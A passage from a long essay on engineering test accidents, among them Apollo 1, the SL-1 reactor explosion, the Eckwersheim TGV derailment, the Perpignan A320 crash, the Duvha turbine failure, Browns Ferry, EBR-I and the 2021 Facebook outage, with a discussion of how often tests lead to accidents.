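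- operations with hazardous gases

The plugs-out test seemed to involve none of these, because the propellant tanks were empty and the explosives could not fire. Oxygen is not itself flammable, and the astronauts were there to breathe it, though someone might have argued that it was a hazardous gas or that a cabin 2 psi above the outside pressure amounted to a pressure test. The danger came from combining the oxygen with live wiring and a cabin full of combustible material, and a list of hazardous operations can easily miss such a combination.

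Reviewers had already classed the same type of test as non-hazardous for Spacecraft 009, which flew without a crew in 1966. Under the rules, such a procedure went back to the safety office only if someone changed it in a way that made it hazardous, so someone else had to recognise the new danger before the safety specialists would see the procedure. Nobody sent it back when a crew, a closed hatch and pure oxygen were added.

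In September 1966 the astronauts asked for an escape drill because they were worried about a later rehearsal, in which the rocket would be full of fuel. Planners put the drill at the end of the plugs-out test, presumably because an unfuelled rocket seemed a safe place to practise. They were judging the test by the main hazard of a launch, but the test had hazards of its own. The crew would be sitting in more oxygen than they would have in orbit, behind a hatch that was slow to open. They also couldn't put out a fire by venting the cabin into a vacuum, which they could at least have tried in space.

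NASA and its contractor took great care with the hazards they recognised. After a propellant tank on another Apollo spacecraft burst at the factory, engineers decided to test the tanks on Grissom's spacecraft. They removed the tanks so that a burst could not destroy the rest of the vehicle, and took them to a remote site approved for hazardous work. They filled the tanks with liquid Freon, which made the test less dangerous. The engineers finished on 7 November 1966, a week after the planners had agreed to seal the crew in with pure oxygen.

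### Would the safety office have noticed?

The panel found that the safety office never received the plugs-out procedure. In a memo that was partly a defence of its own conduct, the office stressed that submitting procedures was the contractor's job. It also complained that the contractor often submitted them late, sometimes only two days before a test, when the rules allowed 30 days for review.

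There was enough time to review the approved procedure, which the contractor issued on 13 December, 45 days before the test. It already included the closed hatch and the oxygen. At 5:30 p.m. on the day before the test, staff received a revision with 209 replacement pages for the 275-page document, although fewer than a quarter of the lines on those pages had changed. The board did not think the revision contributed to the accident, but the late change prevented people from getting to know the procedure properly.

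A safety review might not have caught the danger. *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch site, quotes the astronaut Frank Borman, who served on the review board, as saying that "none of us" had seriously considered a fire in the spacecraft. But safety staff would at least have been asked to look for dangers, and they would have had less interest than the test team in keeping to the schedule. The panel found that safety staff on the Titan rocket programme read every test procedure, whether or not an engineer had called it hazardous.

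### Warnings about fire

A Senate committee later asked why nobody had recognised the hazard. According to the excerpt from its report published by NASA, the committee received only one explanation, which was that a fire needs fuel, oxygen and a source of ignition, and NASA officials believed they had eliminated every source of ignition.

The team relied entirely on preventing sparks, but the condition of the spacecraft gave them little reason for confidence. The review board found defects in the design, manufacture and installation of its wiring. Some procedures required people to disconnect electrical plugs while the power was on. On the day of the test, under the written procedure, power went to an uncapped cable whose instrument had been removed. Engineers were also short of parts and had not finished fitting protective covers over wiring in the crew compartment, but they had judged this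 acceptable for the test. No one has shown that either the cable or the missing covers caused the fire, but both should have concerned the team.

Fires had broken out in pure oxygen before. In September 1962 one started in a simulated spacecraft cabin at Brooks Air Force Base in Texas, and two months later another burned four men in a US Navy chamber in Philadelphia. Everyone inside survived both fires. The two chambers held oxygen at about 5 psi, less than a third of the pressure in the Apollo cabin. In April 1966 an Apollo air-supply unit caught fire during a test in California with nobody inside the chamber. A Soviet cosmonaut trainee, Valentin Bondarenko, had died after a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber in 1961, but Soviet authorities kept this secret until the 1980s, so NASA could not have learned from it.

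NASA also received a direct warning in September 1966, when Hilliard Paige, an executive at General Electric, wrote to Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo spacecraft programme. Paige advised Shea not to rely too heavily on the good record of earlier spacecraft that used pure oxygen. Shea replied that NASA probably had enough margin to keep a fire from starting, but would have problems if one did.

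Shea's answer is a good reason to call the test hazardous. If three people are protected only by a fire never starting, they are in danger even when a fire is unlikely. The 1962 fires should have led to the same conclusion, since they happened in chambers that had much less oxygen and that people had also considered safe enough to occupy.

The best argument in NASA's favour was its experience. It had used pure oxygen throughout its two earlier crewed programmes, Mercury and Gemini, without a cabin fire. During the vacuum chamber tests, Grissom's own spacecraft had spent 6 hours and 15 minutes filled with oxygen at above sea-level pressure, two and a half times as long as it spent that way on the pad before the fire began. But a few hours without a fire are weak evidence of safety. Even if such a cabin caught fire once every 20 hours on average, it would have about a 73% chance of getting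 through 6 hours and 15 minutes safely. The record of Mercury and Gemini was longer, but it came from different spacecraft with different wiring and contents. It was also evidence only of how often fires start, not of whether a crew could survive one.

### What followed from the classification

The board concluded that the organisations responsible for the test "failed to identify it as being hazardous". *Moonport* reports that Kennedy's safety office regarded this finding as the key to the board's report. All but two of the board's members worked for NASA, so they had little motive to exaggerate the agency's failings.

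Because nobody had called the test hazardous, neither the crew nor the pad workers had emergency procedures for a fire inside the cabin. No fire, rescue or medical team was standing by. The emergency equipment near the spacecraft was unsuitable for the thick smoke, and the escape route had steps, sliding doors and sharp turns. *Moonport* notes that Kennedy's plans for hazardous operations already included many of the precautions the board recommended.

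The hatch was a more fundamental problem. According to *Moonport*, it took a minute and a half to open. The inner hatch opened inward, so pressure in the cabin held it shut. If the cabin pressure were 2 psi higher than the pressure outside, for example, it would hold a 1,000-square-inch hatch shut with 2,000 pounds of force, far more than an astronaut can pull against. A crew would normally have released the excess pressure first, but the fire raised the pressure faster than they could vent it. The board found that the astronauts could never have escaped, because they could not open the hatch before the cabin burst and were unconscious soon afterwards.

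A rescue team might have made only a limited difference. The cabin burst 14 seconds after the first report of fire, and firemen waiting at the pad could not have opened the hatches in that time. They might still have been faster than the untrained workers, who took about five minutes. By then resuscitation was impossible, according to medical opinion cited by the Senate committee, which also noted that the chances had fallen rapidly once the men lost consciousness. There might still have been some chance after two minutes, but nobody knows.

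Classifying the test as hazardous would have mattered most if it had led someone to change the test. With air in the cabin, or with the hatch open as planned in September, a small electrical fault would have been much less likely to kill anyone. NASA could also have measured the danger without a crew. After the accident, engineers in Houston set fire to a full-scale mock-up of the cabin and closely reproduced the course of the real fire. The same experiment in 1966 would probably have settled whether the test was hazardous.

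### What NASA changed

The board warned that safety changes could create new dangers. A hatch that opens easily helps the crew escape only on the ground, and it must not open by accident in space. Fire burns less fiercely in a mixture of gases than in pure oxygen, but if the equipment that controls the mixture fails, the crew may get too little oxygen. The board therefore recommended strict limits on combustible material, fire tests in full-scale mock-ups and further study of adding a second gas, but it did not tell NASA to abandon pure oxygen.

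After more fire tests, NASA replaced the pure oxygen in the cabin on the launch pad with a mixture of about 60% oxygen and 40% nitrogen, while the astronauts breathed pure oxygen through their suits. At normal air pressure, this mixture contained about 8.8 psi of oxygen, nearly three times as much as in air but about half of what the Apollo 1 cabin had held. After launch, the cabin vented down to about 5 psi, and oxygen gradually replaced the nitrogen.

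Engineers also removed or replaced much of the flammable material. They made the outer layer of the spacesuits from a glass-fibre fabric instead of nylon, protected the wiring better, and replaced the old hatches with a single one that opened outward in seconds. NASA first flew a crew in the redesigned spacecraft in October 1968, on Apollo 7.

The board recommended that managers continually monitor the safety of every ground test, including those not labelled hazardous. It wanted crews and ground staff to practise emergency procedures regularly. It also said that no test should begin unless everyone involved had received the procedure and any major changes to it well in advance.

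## Was the SL-1 explosion a test accident?

The SL-1 explosion was a test accident only in the broad sense that includes preparing for a test and restoring the system afterwards, because nobody was testing the reactor when it exploded. The small American reactor had been off for 11 days. On 3 January 1961 the day crew finished putting wires into its core to measure neutrons, and that evening three men were reconnecting the control rod drives, which had been disconnected to make room for the wires. At 9:01 p.m., one of them apparently pulled a control rod much too far out by hand. All three died in the first fatal reactor accident in the United States.

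### What the men were doing

The US Army wanted small nuclear plants for radar stations in the Arctic, where shipping diesel fuel was expensive and sometimes dangerous. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor*, Argonne National Laboratory designed the prototype, and a contractor, Combustion Engineering, ran it with military crews who were training for such stations. The reactor produced 3 MW of heat at full power, about a thousandth as much as Chernobyl's Unit 4. It stood at the National Reactor Testing Station in Idaho, whose name may help explain why people list SL-1 among test accidents.

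Tardiff's *Some Aspects of the WTR and SL-1 Accidents* (1962), a US Atomic Energy Commission paper, describes the work, which used 44 aluminium wires containing small pieces of a cobalt alloy. Neutrons make cobalt radioactive, so engineers could later remove the wires and work out how much power each part of the core had produced. The measurement would have begun only when the reactor was running again, and the wires needed exposure equivalent to about 12 days at full power.

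To reach the core, crews had moved concrete shielding blocks and taken off some control rod drives. The evening crew had to lower the water in the reactor vessel, put shield plugs back in its lid, reassemble the drives and put the blocks back, so that the reactor could start the next morning. Everyone concerned considered the reassembly to be routine, and no reactor engineer was due to attend.

The measurement itself was fairly harmless, since the wires would have sat in a reactor that was running normally. The danger came from the work needed to install them. The same hazard also arose during ordinary maintenance, when crews removed the drives, but without the measurement the crew would apparently have had no drives to reconnect that night. Anyone deciding whether the measurement was worthwhile should have considered the risk of that work.

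### How far the rod was supposed to move

A shaft ran from the central control rod up through the vessel's lid and ended in a toothed rack, which the drive normally moved. To reassemble the drive, a worker attached a lifting tool to the rack, raised the rod a few inches and fitted a C-clamp to hold it up. He then removed the tool, put on a washer and nut, and reattached the tool. Finally, he lifted the rod again to free the clamp and lowered the rod onto a spring.

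Operators had explicit instructions not to lift a rod more than 4 inches by hand. But they had to judge the height for themselves, and no mechanical stop prevented them from pulling the rod all the way out.

The company that dismantled the reactor for the Commission found the nut, the washer and the lifting tool on the central rack. In General Electric's *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation* (1962), it concluded that the man was probably making the second lift, to free the clamp. The important heights were these:

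| Height of the central rod above its lowest position | What happens there |
|---|---|
| About 3 inches | The C-clamp holds the rod |
| 4 inches | The operators' limit for lifting by hand |
| 16.7 inches | The reactor becomes critical (estimate) |
| 17.6 inches | The reactor becomes prompt critical (estimate) |
| 20 inches, give or take half an inch | The metal sheath around the rod collapses and traps it |

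The critical height was 12.7 inches above the limit, but prompt critical, where delayed neutrons no longer slow the rise in power, was only another 0.9 inch up. Judging by later trials, even a casual pull would have moved the rod through that last 0.9 inch in about 20 milliseconds, too fast for a man who had gone too far to notice and put the rod back.

In the laboratory's history, Jay Kunze, a physicist who worked on the investigation, later recalled a rod height of 26¼ inches. The 1962 report's figure of 20 inches is probably more reliable because it comes from an examination of the trapped rod. Both heights are well past the point at which the reactor would go prompt critical.

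With the rod at 20 inches, power grew by a factor of about 2.7 every four milliseconds and peaked at about 19,000 MW, more than 6,000 times the reactor's rating. The burst was so short that it released only as much energy as SL-1 produced in 43 seconds at full power, but this was enough to vaporize fuel in the middle of the core. Steam ended the chain reaction and drove the seven feet of water above the core into the lid at about 160 feet per second. The impact produced pressures of around 10,000 psi and threw the vessel about nine feet into the air.

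The wires were meant to measure the reactor in normal operation, but they recorded the explosion instead. They had never been in an operating reactor before, so all their radioactivity came from the power burst, and investigators used it to calculate the energy released.

### How the half-assembled reactor made things worse

The explosion was more destructive because the reactor vessel was only partly filled and its heavy lid was bolted on. The crew had pumped the water down to two and a half feet below the lid, as instructed, which left the water room to pick up speed. A follow-up report, General Electric's *Additional Analysis of the SL-1 Excursion* (1962), judged that a full vessel would probably not have been thrown upwards. According to the earlier report, the most destructive effects would not have happened with the lid off.

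The five shield plugs were in place, but nobody had bolted them down yet. All five flew out, and one impaled a crew member. General Electric noted that four of the five would have stayed in the lid if the crew had secured each plug before starting on the next.

The water was also fairly cool, at 90 to 100°F. Steam stopped the power from rising, and cool water takes longer to boil. The company estimated that peak power would probably have been a tenth as high if the water had been at its boiling point.

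These conditions were a normal part of reassembling the reactor, and each was harmless as long as the reactor stayed shut down. SL-1 exploded during this work, but people who plan a test tend to think about the system before the work starts and after it is finished.

### Why one rod was enough

The designers had left room for 59 fuel assemblies and nine control rods. Early experiments showed that 40 assemblies and five rods would be enough, and a smaller core was easier to transport to the Arctic. But shrinking the core gave the central rod an unusually large share of the control. Withdrawing it could start the reactor even with the other four rods fully inserted.

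The margin also shrank as the core aged. The fuel contained much more uranium than the reactor needed at first, so that it would last three years. Designers balanced the excess with neutron-absorbing boron, which is gradually used up. After failing to mix the boron into the fuel, they welded boron strips to the sides of the fuel assemblies. The strips bowed and corroded. In August 1960 inspectors removed an assembly that had lost both of its strips and later recovered pieces from the core.

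According to Tardiff, the height at which the central rod alone made the reactor critical fell from 19.2 inches early in the core's life to 16.1 inches by February 1960 and 14.3 by September. Engineers expected some change as the boron was used up, but the core was gaining reactivity faster than they had predicted, perhaps because it was also losing boron. In November they added strips of cadmium, another absorber, but did not measure the central rod's critical height again.

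The 16.7 inches in the table is therefore a calculation. The Commission's investigation board put the critical height at 14 to 16 inches. Based on the last measurement, the margin above the 4-inch limit was only 10.3 inches, though the cadmium had presumably increased it.

Early in the core's life, a 20-inch lift would have taken the rod only 0.8 inch past the critical height, perhaps leaving the reactor just short of prompt critical. The core's ageing, including its loss of boron, may therefore have made the same mistake much more dangerous. Lifting the central rod was enough to explain the explosion, so the investigators didn't need to assume that more boron fell out that night.

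### Could a man have lifted it that fast?

General Electric built a mock-up with a spare central rod in a pool of water and asked several people to pull it up with the tool from the accident. Engineers timed the rod as it rose the 3.3 inches from the critical height to 20 inches.

| How they pulled | Time from 16.7 to 20 inches |
|---|---|
| As hard as possible, holding the tool near the bottom | 45 to 49 milliseconds |
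| As hard as possible, holding the tool at the top | 94 milliseconds |
| On a stuck rod that suddenly came free | 56 milliseconds |
| Casually, taking the rod all the way out | 75 milliseconds |

The engineers then simulated the reactor's response on a computer. The steady pull that best matched the evidence took about 125 milliseconds, slower than even the casual pull, so a man could easily have raised the rod fast enough. He was probably not pulling with all his strength to remove the rod, because it would then have been far above 20 inches when its sheath collapsed. A quick pull that he stopped or did not follow through would also fit the evidence.

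The investigators looked for other ways the rod could have risen. Explosives experts from the Stanford Research Institute examined the core and ruled out a chemical explosive. Radiation could have split enough water to make an explosive amount of hydrogen, but a hydrogen explosion under the lid would have thrown up all five loose plugs and pulled their rods with them. The other four rods were still essentially at the bottom, even though each was lighter than the central one.

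### Why did he lift it so far?

The rod may have stuck, and a man pulling hard on it might have been unable to stop when it came free. SL-1's logs recorded 4,300 rod movements, 84 of them unsatisfactory in some way. Crews noted 33 instances of sluggish or sticking rods in the last two months of 1960 alone. They had become used to this, formally reported very little of it, and did not tell the Commission that it was getting more frequent.

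A stuck rod is the most natural explanation for such a large movement, and the central rod had a history of sticking, according to a later account from Idaho National Laboratory. But there is no direct evidence that the rod stuck that evening. If the man was making the second lift, someone had already raised the same rod about three inches without trouble. That weakens the theory only a little, because the rods stuck erratically.

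He may also have misjudged the pull. The procedure relied on a person stopping in the right place, and the written instructions did not warn of the danger. However, operators learned about the danger in training, and he pulled the rod 20 inches when the procedure called for only four. Investigators asked other crew members whether they had known that removing the central rod would start the reactor. They answered "Of course!" and said they had often talked about yanking it out if the Russians attacked their radar station.

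Some people have suggested that one of the men pulled the rod on purpose. If so, the explosion was not an accident. The crew members' remarks show that an operator could have known how to do it, but they are not evidence that anyone wanted to. The lifting trials count slightly against the idea, since someone determined to destroy the reactor would probably have pulled harder. General Electric proposed no motive.

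The reason the rod was pulled will probably never be known. The men left no account, nobody was in the control room, and most of the instruments that could have recorded the reactor's behaviour were switched off, as the procedures allowed. The physical evidence shows where the rod was and roughly how fast it moved, but several kinds of pull would have left the same traces.

### Earlier accidents and the single-rod rule

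Thompson and Beckerley (1964), in *The Technology of Nuclear Reactor Safety*, counted SL-1 as the third recorded accident in which someone lifted control rods by hand. In December 1949, an operator at Los Alamos was testing two new control rods, lifting them by hand and checking how quickly they dropped, when the reactor went out of control. That was a test accident in the ordinary sense. In June 1952, someone at Argonne pulled the central rod out of an experimental assembly by hand, and four people received doses of radiation.

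Argonne began work on SL-1 about three years later and designed a reactor that a person could start in the same way. Thompson and Beckerley thought this happened partly because nobody had written down the lesson. Safety inspections were also unlikely to catch the problem. According to Tardiff, most of the formal inspections dealt with radiation protection and industrial safety, and the teams included no reactor engineers. Only two fully independent reviews covered the reactor itself, and both took place before Combustion Engineering had operated it for long.

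According to Idaho National Laboratory, Robert Wilson, an Atomic Energy Commissioner, told a congressional committee in June 1961 that in future designs, moving a single control rod would not make a reactor critical. The following year, General Electric recommended a similar rule that moving one rod should not make a reactor critical when all the others are in the positions that suppress the reaction most. The company allowed exceptions for unusual requirements, but designers would have to justify them and prepare special procedures and safeguards. It also recommended mechanical restraints to keep people from moving rods by hand during normal maintenance.

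A reactor may need more control rods or a larger core to meet the rule, and SL-1's designers had wanted a small one. But the rule protects the crew better than an instruction to stop at 4 inches. In a reactor that met the rule, the central rod could have come all the way out without starting a chain reaction, whether the man was freeing a stuck rod, misjudging his pull or acting deliberately.

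## What makes a test more dangerous than ordinary running?

Safeguards such as speed limits, cooling and automatic controls that overrule a careless operator usually keep a system safe in ordinary use. A test may have to suspend one of these, or it may add a hazard that is absent from normal running, as the work at SL-1 did. Other tests have required crews to drive a train faster than its speed control would allow or to shut off the coolant to a reactor.

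### Going past the normal limits

On 14 November 2015 a French high-speed train overturned on a curve at Eckwersheim, near Strasbourg, while its crew were testing a new line. Of the 53 people aboard, 11 died and 21 suffered serious injuries.

BEA-TT's official investigation, *Rapport d’enquête technique sur le déraillement d’une rame TGV* (2017), describes how engineers test a new line. They run an instrumented train over it at increasing speeds, measuring the forces on the train and the behaviour of the track and overhead wires. They finish at 10% above the line's maximum speed, to allow for the tolerances of speedometers and safety equipment. Passenger trains would run at up to 320 km/h on the main part of this line, so the test target there was 352 km/h. On the curve where the new line joined the old one, the limit would be 160 km/h, so the target was 176 km/h.

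The investigators calculated that the train could overturn in the curve only above 235 km/h, so 176 km/h would have been safe. But the crew took the curve at about 255 km/h because they had started braking about 12 seconds too late.

The test set-up made late braking much more dangerous than usual. Staff had switched off the automatic speed control, which prevents trains from exceeding the permitted speed by more than 15 km/h. The test speeds were also set without regard to the 170 km/h limit that would apply to ordinary trains for the last 2.9 km before the curve. That limit existed because of a device that detects overheated wheel bearings, and the railway disregarded it because it wanted an approval that would stay valid if it later changed such equipment. The test crew had to slow by 154 km/h for the curve, compared with only 10 km/h for an ordinary driver who obeyed the limit.

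| Position | Limit planned for ordinary trains | Speed set for the test | Speed of the test train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 km before the curve | 170 km/h | 330 km/h | 325–330 km/h |
| 1.8 km before the curve, where the final braking began | 170 km/h | 330 km/h | 329 km/h |
| Start of the curve | 160 km/h | 176 km/h | 265 km/h |
| Where the curve reaches its full sharpness | 160 km/h | 176 km/h | 255 km/h |

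On a slower run that morning, the crew had braked too soon by mistake, and the train got down to 176 km/h about 2 km early. Nobody noticed the mistake, so the crew took the 2 km as spare distance and moved the braking point closer to the curve. The investigators suspected that the early braking happened because someone had confused one kilometre marker with another.

The crew also misunderstood each other about how to brake. The manager supervising the drivers expected the driver to apply the electric brake and keep it on until the stronger air brakes took over. Instead, the driver released it to hold the required test speed of 330 km/h. The manager didn't notice because he was struggling to understand a call from the test director over the intercom.

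Drivers of ordinary trains mostly work alone and follow fixed rules on a line they know. This crew worked out its own braking points during a 23-minute stop between runs, with no standard method. The organisers wanted the train to cover as much of each section as possible at the full test speed, which encouraged crews to brake as late as they could.

A test run on the parallel track three days earlier had been a warning. The train had to slow from 330 to 230 km/h within 1,230 metres but needed more than 2,000, so it overshot by a wide margin. The test team were fairly pleased, because a run that was too slow might not have counted, and the test director recorded that there was nothing to report. Systra, the engineering company in charge of the tests, had covered excessive speed in general in its risk analysis but had not identified the sharp curve at the end of the fast section.

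Nineteen of the people on the train were outside guests, mostly relatives and friends of staff, and two of them died. The rules allowed up to 20 guests. The investigators concluded that the guests had not contributed to the derailment, but their presence added to the casualties and did not help with the measurements.

The overspeed run may also have been unnecessary on this curve. On other recent lines, such runs had revealed no problems that runs at normal speed missed, and engineers could calculate most of the same forces by computer. When testing resumed in 2016, the speed control was back on, and the railway used simulations to get the damaged curve approved. BEA-TT still considered some runs above the limit useful, partly to check the simulations, but saw no need for them to cover every stretch of a line to its ends.

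### Relying on the protection under test

On 27 November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people aboard. *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French civil aviation investigators, describes the flight as a check of the aircraft's systems at the end of a lease. XL Airways Germany was about to return the aircraft to Air New Zealand. The pilots lost control while checking the system meant to stop the aircraft from stalling.

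A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. Pilots have to raise the nose as an aircraft slows, which makes the angle steeper. An A320's computers measure the angle with small vanes on the fuselage and intervene before the wing stalls.

According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the investigators' final report, the pilot begins the check by reducing thrust to idle and letting the speed fall by one knot per second. The computers should first stop trimming the nose upwards, and later apply full thrust. Finally, they should hold the wing below the angle at which it stalls, even with the control stick pulled all the way back.

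Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed the aircraft, probably without properly covering the gaps around the sensors. Water got into at least two of the three sensors. It froze at about 32,000 feet, locking two vanes at angles normal for cruising. The computers would keep receiving readings that required no action, however slowly the aircraft flew.

The captain pulled the stick all the way back, expecting the protections to act, but they didn't. The automatic trim, which should have stopped, moved the stabiliser on the tail to its full nose-up position. The third sensor still worked and set off a stall warning at 99 knots. The captain applied full thrust but left the stabiliser where it was, and the thrust and stabiliser together pushed the nose up more strongly than he could counter with the stick. The aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the warning.

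Airline pilots normally stay well above stalling speed, so the frozen sensors might have made no difference on an ordinary flight. The sensors became dangerous because the pilots were relying on the protection to end the manoeuvre. Pilots testing such a protection can tell that it has failed only by going slightly past the point where it should act, so they need another way of knowing when to stop.

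Airbus told crews in its manual to expect that the system might not work and to decide beforehand how they would end the check. A test engineer was to brief the pilots on the minimum speeds for the aircraft's weight, and they were to stay above 10,000 feet. This crew began at about 4,000 feet. When the captain asked for the speeds, the Air New Zealand pilot told him to keep pulling back until the automatic thrust came on. If the pilots had known the speeds, they could have recognised the fault the check was meant to reveal as soon as the aircraft flew slower than the protection should have allowed.

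The two pilots from XL had no specific training for check flights. The Air New Zealand pilot was authorised for them but had never flown one. The other four people aboard, three engineers and a New Zealand aviation official, were travelling on to Frankfurt and had no part in the manoeuvre.

### Creating the danger a safety device should stop

A steam turbine can burst if it spins too fast. It may reach such speeds if its generator suddenly loses its connection to the grid, because the steam then has little to push against. Turbines therefore have a trip mechanism that shuts off the steam when they exceed a set speed. At Duvha, a coal-fired power station in South Africa, operators had to prove once a year that the trip worked, which meant making the turbine run too fast.

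Operators tested Unit 4 on 9 February 2011, after disconnecting it from the grid. The turbine normally turns at 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). According to a committee briefing published by People's Assembly, a website that follows South Africa's parliament, the mechanical trip and the electro-hydraulic governor both failed to limit the speed. Once the turbine passed 3,500 rpm, the operators had only seconds to press the emergency buttons. It broke up at about 4,100 rpm, throwing out blades and bearing parts and starting a fire. The force pulling a blade outwards grows with the square of the speed, so at 4,100 rpm it was nearly 1.9 times normal.

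Eskom, the power company, published the investigation's findings in a statement reproduced in Politicsweb's *Eskom's profits at R12.8bn so far*. The investigators identified the root cause as a change the station made to the governor's controller in 2004, and the direct cause as an operator's failure to follow the test procedure. The change matters more for understanding the risk, because it let the turbine accelerate so quickly that there was hardly any time to correct a mistake. The governor was the backup in case the trip failed, so the operators were in effect unintentionally testing it too.

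Skipping the test would not have made the turbine safe. An untested trip can seize up unnoticed, and the same faults might have destroyed Unit 4 in service if it had suddenly lost its load. But a sudden loss of load is rare, while the test deliberately produced a similar danger every year.

The accident injured nobody. Eskom's insurers agreed to pay, and the company expected to have the unit running again by mid-2012. Until then, the country had less electricity, and Eskom's customers bore part of the risk of a test in which they had no say. Unit 4 supplied 575 MW at full power, about 1.4% of Eskom's total supply, according to the energy minister's answer in People's Assembly's *National Assembly Question 1310*. In November, Fin24's *Eskom reports 600MW electricity shortage* (2011) warned that the loss could bring back power cuts because the system had so little spare capacity.

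### Using a dangerous tool

At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the danger came entirely from the testing tool. Cables ran from the control rooms into a room below and out through holes in its walls. *Fission Stories #98* (Lochbaum, 2012) explains that sealing the holes protected the operators from radioactive air that could leak through and rise to them. On 22 March 1975, a worker looked for leaks with a lit candle, whose flame would flicker in a draught. According to the NRC, the candle set fire to a temporary polyurethane seal, and the fire spread to the cables.

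The fire damaged the cable room and the Unit 1 reactor building, and both working reactors shut down. A description held by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory mentions substantial damage to the wiring for power, control and instruments. Staff later removed the fuel from both reactors. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal company that owned the plant, bore the immediate loss. But operators need those cables to monitor and cool a reactor, so a worse fire could also have endangered people outside the plant.

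An air leak would have mattered only if there had been radioactive air on the other side. The candle was dangerous whether the seal leaked or not. The testers could easily have used a strip of tissue paper instead, which also moves in a draught. People planning a test naturally think about what the system might do, but can easily forget to consider what their own equipment might do.

The NRC, which had started work only that January, set up a special group to draw lessons from the fire. *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976) presented the results. New fire rules for American nuclear plants followed.

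### Shutting off cooling and automatic control

In 1955, engineers at the Idaho test station chose to test their reactor, EBR-I, without cooling or automatic shutdown. They had noticed that when little coolant was flowing, its reactivity could rise as it warmed up, and they wanted to measure the effect. Designers want reactivity to fall as a reactor heats up, so that an overheating reactor tends to slow down.

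Walter Zinn, the director of Argonne National Laboratory, had the coolant flow shut off to get the fuel hot enough, according to Idaho National Laboratory. He also had the automatic shutdown disconnected, because it would have stopped the reactor before it reached the test temperature. Zinn knew, and told the Atomic Energy Commission, that the fuel might melt unless the operators shut the reactor down at exactly the right moment.

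On 29 November the power rose faster than expected. Touran (2022) writes that the operator pressed the slow-shutdown button instead of the fast-shutdown button. The rise paused for a moment, then continued to a peak of about 9,000 kilowatts before the fast shutdown took effect. By then, fuel in about half of the core had reached its melting point. The peak would have been only about 5,600 kilowatts if the fast shutdown had begun a tenth of a second earlier, but a person choosing between two buttons cannot reliably act that precisely.

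The experiment also failed to produce its main measurement. The sensor meant to make a fast record of the fuel's temperature had apparently short-circuited before the start, and the power trace ran off the top of the chart. If the engineers had checked the sensor beforehand, they could have learned that they were about to risk a meltdown without being able to collect the data they wanted.

No one received a significant dose of radiation, and the reactor had already done its main job, so the loss fell mostly on the government that owned it. According to *The EBR-I Meltdown*, Argonne's final report on the core, workers had to build a temporary shielded enclosure on top of the reactor to remove the core. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the Commission decided not to inform the public, and the news leaked in April 1956.

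Zinn accepted a risk of melting EBR-I's core, but he did not intend to melt it. Thompson and Beckerley still included EBR-I among planned experiments that were not really accidents in the sense of being totally unexpected. The engineers found that the reactor had behaved strangely because its fuel elements bent towards the heat. Argonne then built another reactor, TREAT, to study what happens while fuel is melting.

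### Measuring a system that people are using

On 4 October 2021 Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram went offline for more than six hours. Facebook (2021) explained that the cause was a command engineers had issued during routine maintenance. The command was meant only to assess the available capacity of the company's backbone, the network that links its data centres, but it took down every connection in the backbone.

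Facebook had an audit tool to stop dangerous commands, but a bug in it let this one through. In Communications of the ACM, the security expert Johnny Young called it alarming that the tool could be a single point of failure. The engineers, like the pilots near Perpignan, were depending on an automatic protection that did not work, though only the pilots had reason to expect that they would need it.

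Whether a measurement is harmless depends on how it works. People tend to assume it is because a measurement is supposed to leave the system unchanged, but a command that gathers information may also be able to change settings. Facebook did not name the command it ran. In *Facebook post-mortems*, Nussbacher (2021) asked a mailing list for network engineers whether anyone could guess it.

The engineers had no separate test set-up and ran the command on the network that carried users' messages. The command also cut off their means of repair. Facebook wrote, in a passage that Nussbacher quotes, that its staff could not reach the data centres in the normal way because the networks were down. Many internal tools had also stopped working because they relied on DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses.

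The harm spread beyond Facebook and its users. According to Uptime Institute's *Too big to fail?* (2021), so many people and machines kept retrying the unreachable sites that they slowed the wider internet and caused problems on mobile networks.

### How common are test accidents?

A list of disasters can show how tests go wrong, but it gives little evidence of how often. Calculating the accident rate requires the total number of tests, and hardly anyone records the tests in which nothing happened. After the Duvha accident, SAnews, the South African government's news agency, quoted Eskom as saying that every power station carries out the same test. The damage at Duvha doesn't show how often such tests destroy a turbine. A worldwide rate of one in every 1,000 tests would be alarming, but at one in 100,000, the test may well be safer than leaving the trip untested.

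Even an exact count would leave a lot of uncertainty, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a company's records show one destroyed turbine in 1,000 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. If the company counted its tests only because a turbine had burst, its estimate will probably be too high.

Accidents and near misses can also go unreported. The public might never have heard of the EBR-I meltdown if the news had not leaked. Before the Eckwersheim accident, the test director's daily report gave no sign that the train had greatly exceeded one of its speed limits.

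The failures that tests prevent are harder still to count. When a test finds a sticking trip mechanism, the usual result is a repair order, and nobody can say for certain whether that turbine would later have burst. The French railway unusually has some evidence, since investigators could say that recent overspeed runs had found nothing extra. That suggests the runs had little value, though they may have had some, because builders who know that a line must pass a test at 352 km/h may build it better.

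Early nuclear research comes closest to having usable figures. Thompson and Beckerley counted nine reactor cores destroyed or seriously damaged by 1964, only two of them on purpose, but their count combines experiments with ordinary operation. They also reviewed experiments with critical assemblies, in which researchers bring nuclear fuel together to find out when a chain reaction starts. Bursts of radiation from these assemblies had killed three people over what Thompson and Beckerley called "literally thousands of experiments". That would be one death for every 670 or so experiments if there were 2,000, or one for every 3,000 if there were 9,000.

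Neither figure would help much in planning a new experiment. Two of the three died at Los Alamos around the end of the Second World War, after stacking the material by hand. The third was one of six people working in the same room as an assembly in Yugoslavia. Thompson and Beckerley saw no compelling reason for anyone to have been nearby in any of these cases. A laboratory that kept its staff behind shielding would have had a much lower risk of death than average, even with as many bursts.

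Some test flights are hard to identify in the records, even though pilots log every flight. An air traffic controller called the A320's last trip a "disguised test flight", according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Earlier that day, XL Airways had filed a similar check of a Boeing 737 as an unscheduled transport flight, mentioning the test only in the box for miscellaneous information. Statistics based on the type of flight would have counted it as airline traffic. A useful accident rate would also have to separate airline pilots checking a leased aircraft from test pilots exploring the limits of a new design, such as the crew who died in a Gulfstream G650 in 2011.

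## When is a trial worth its risk?

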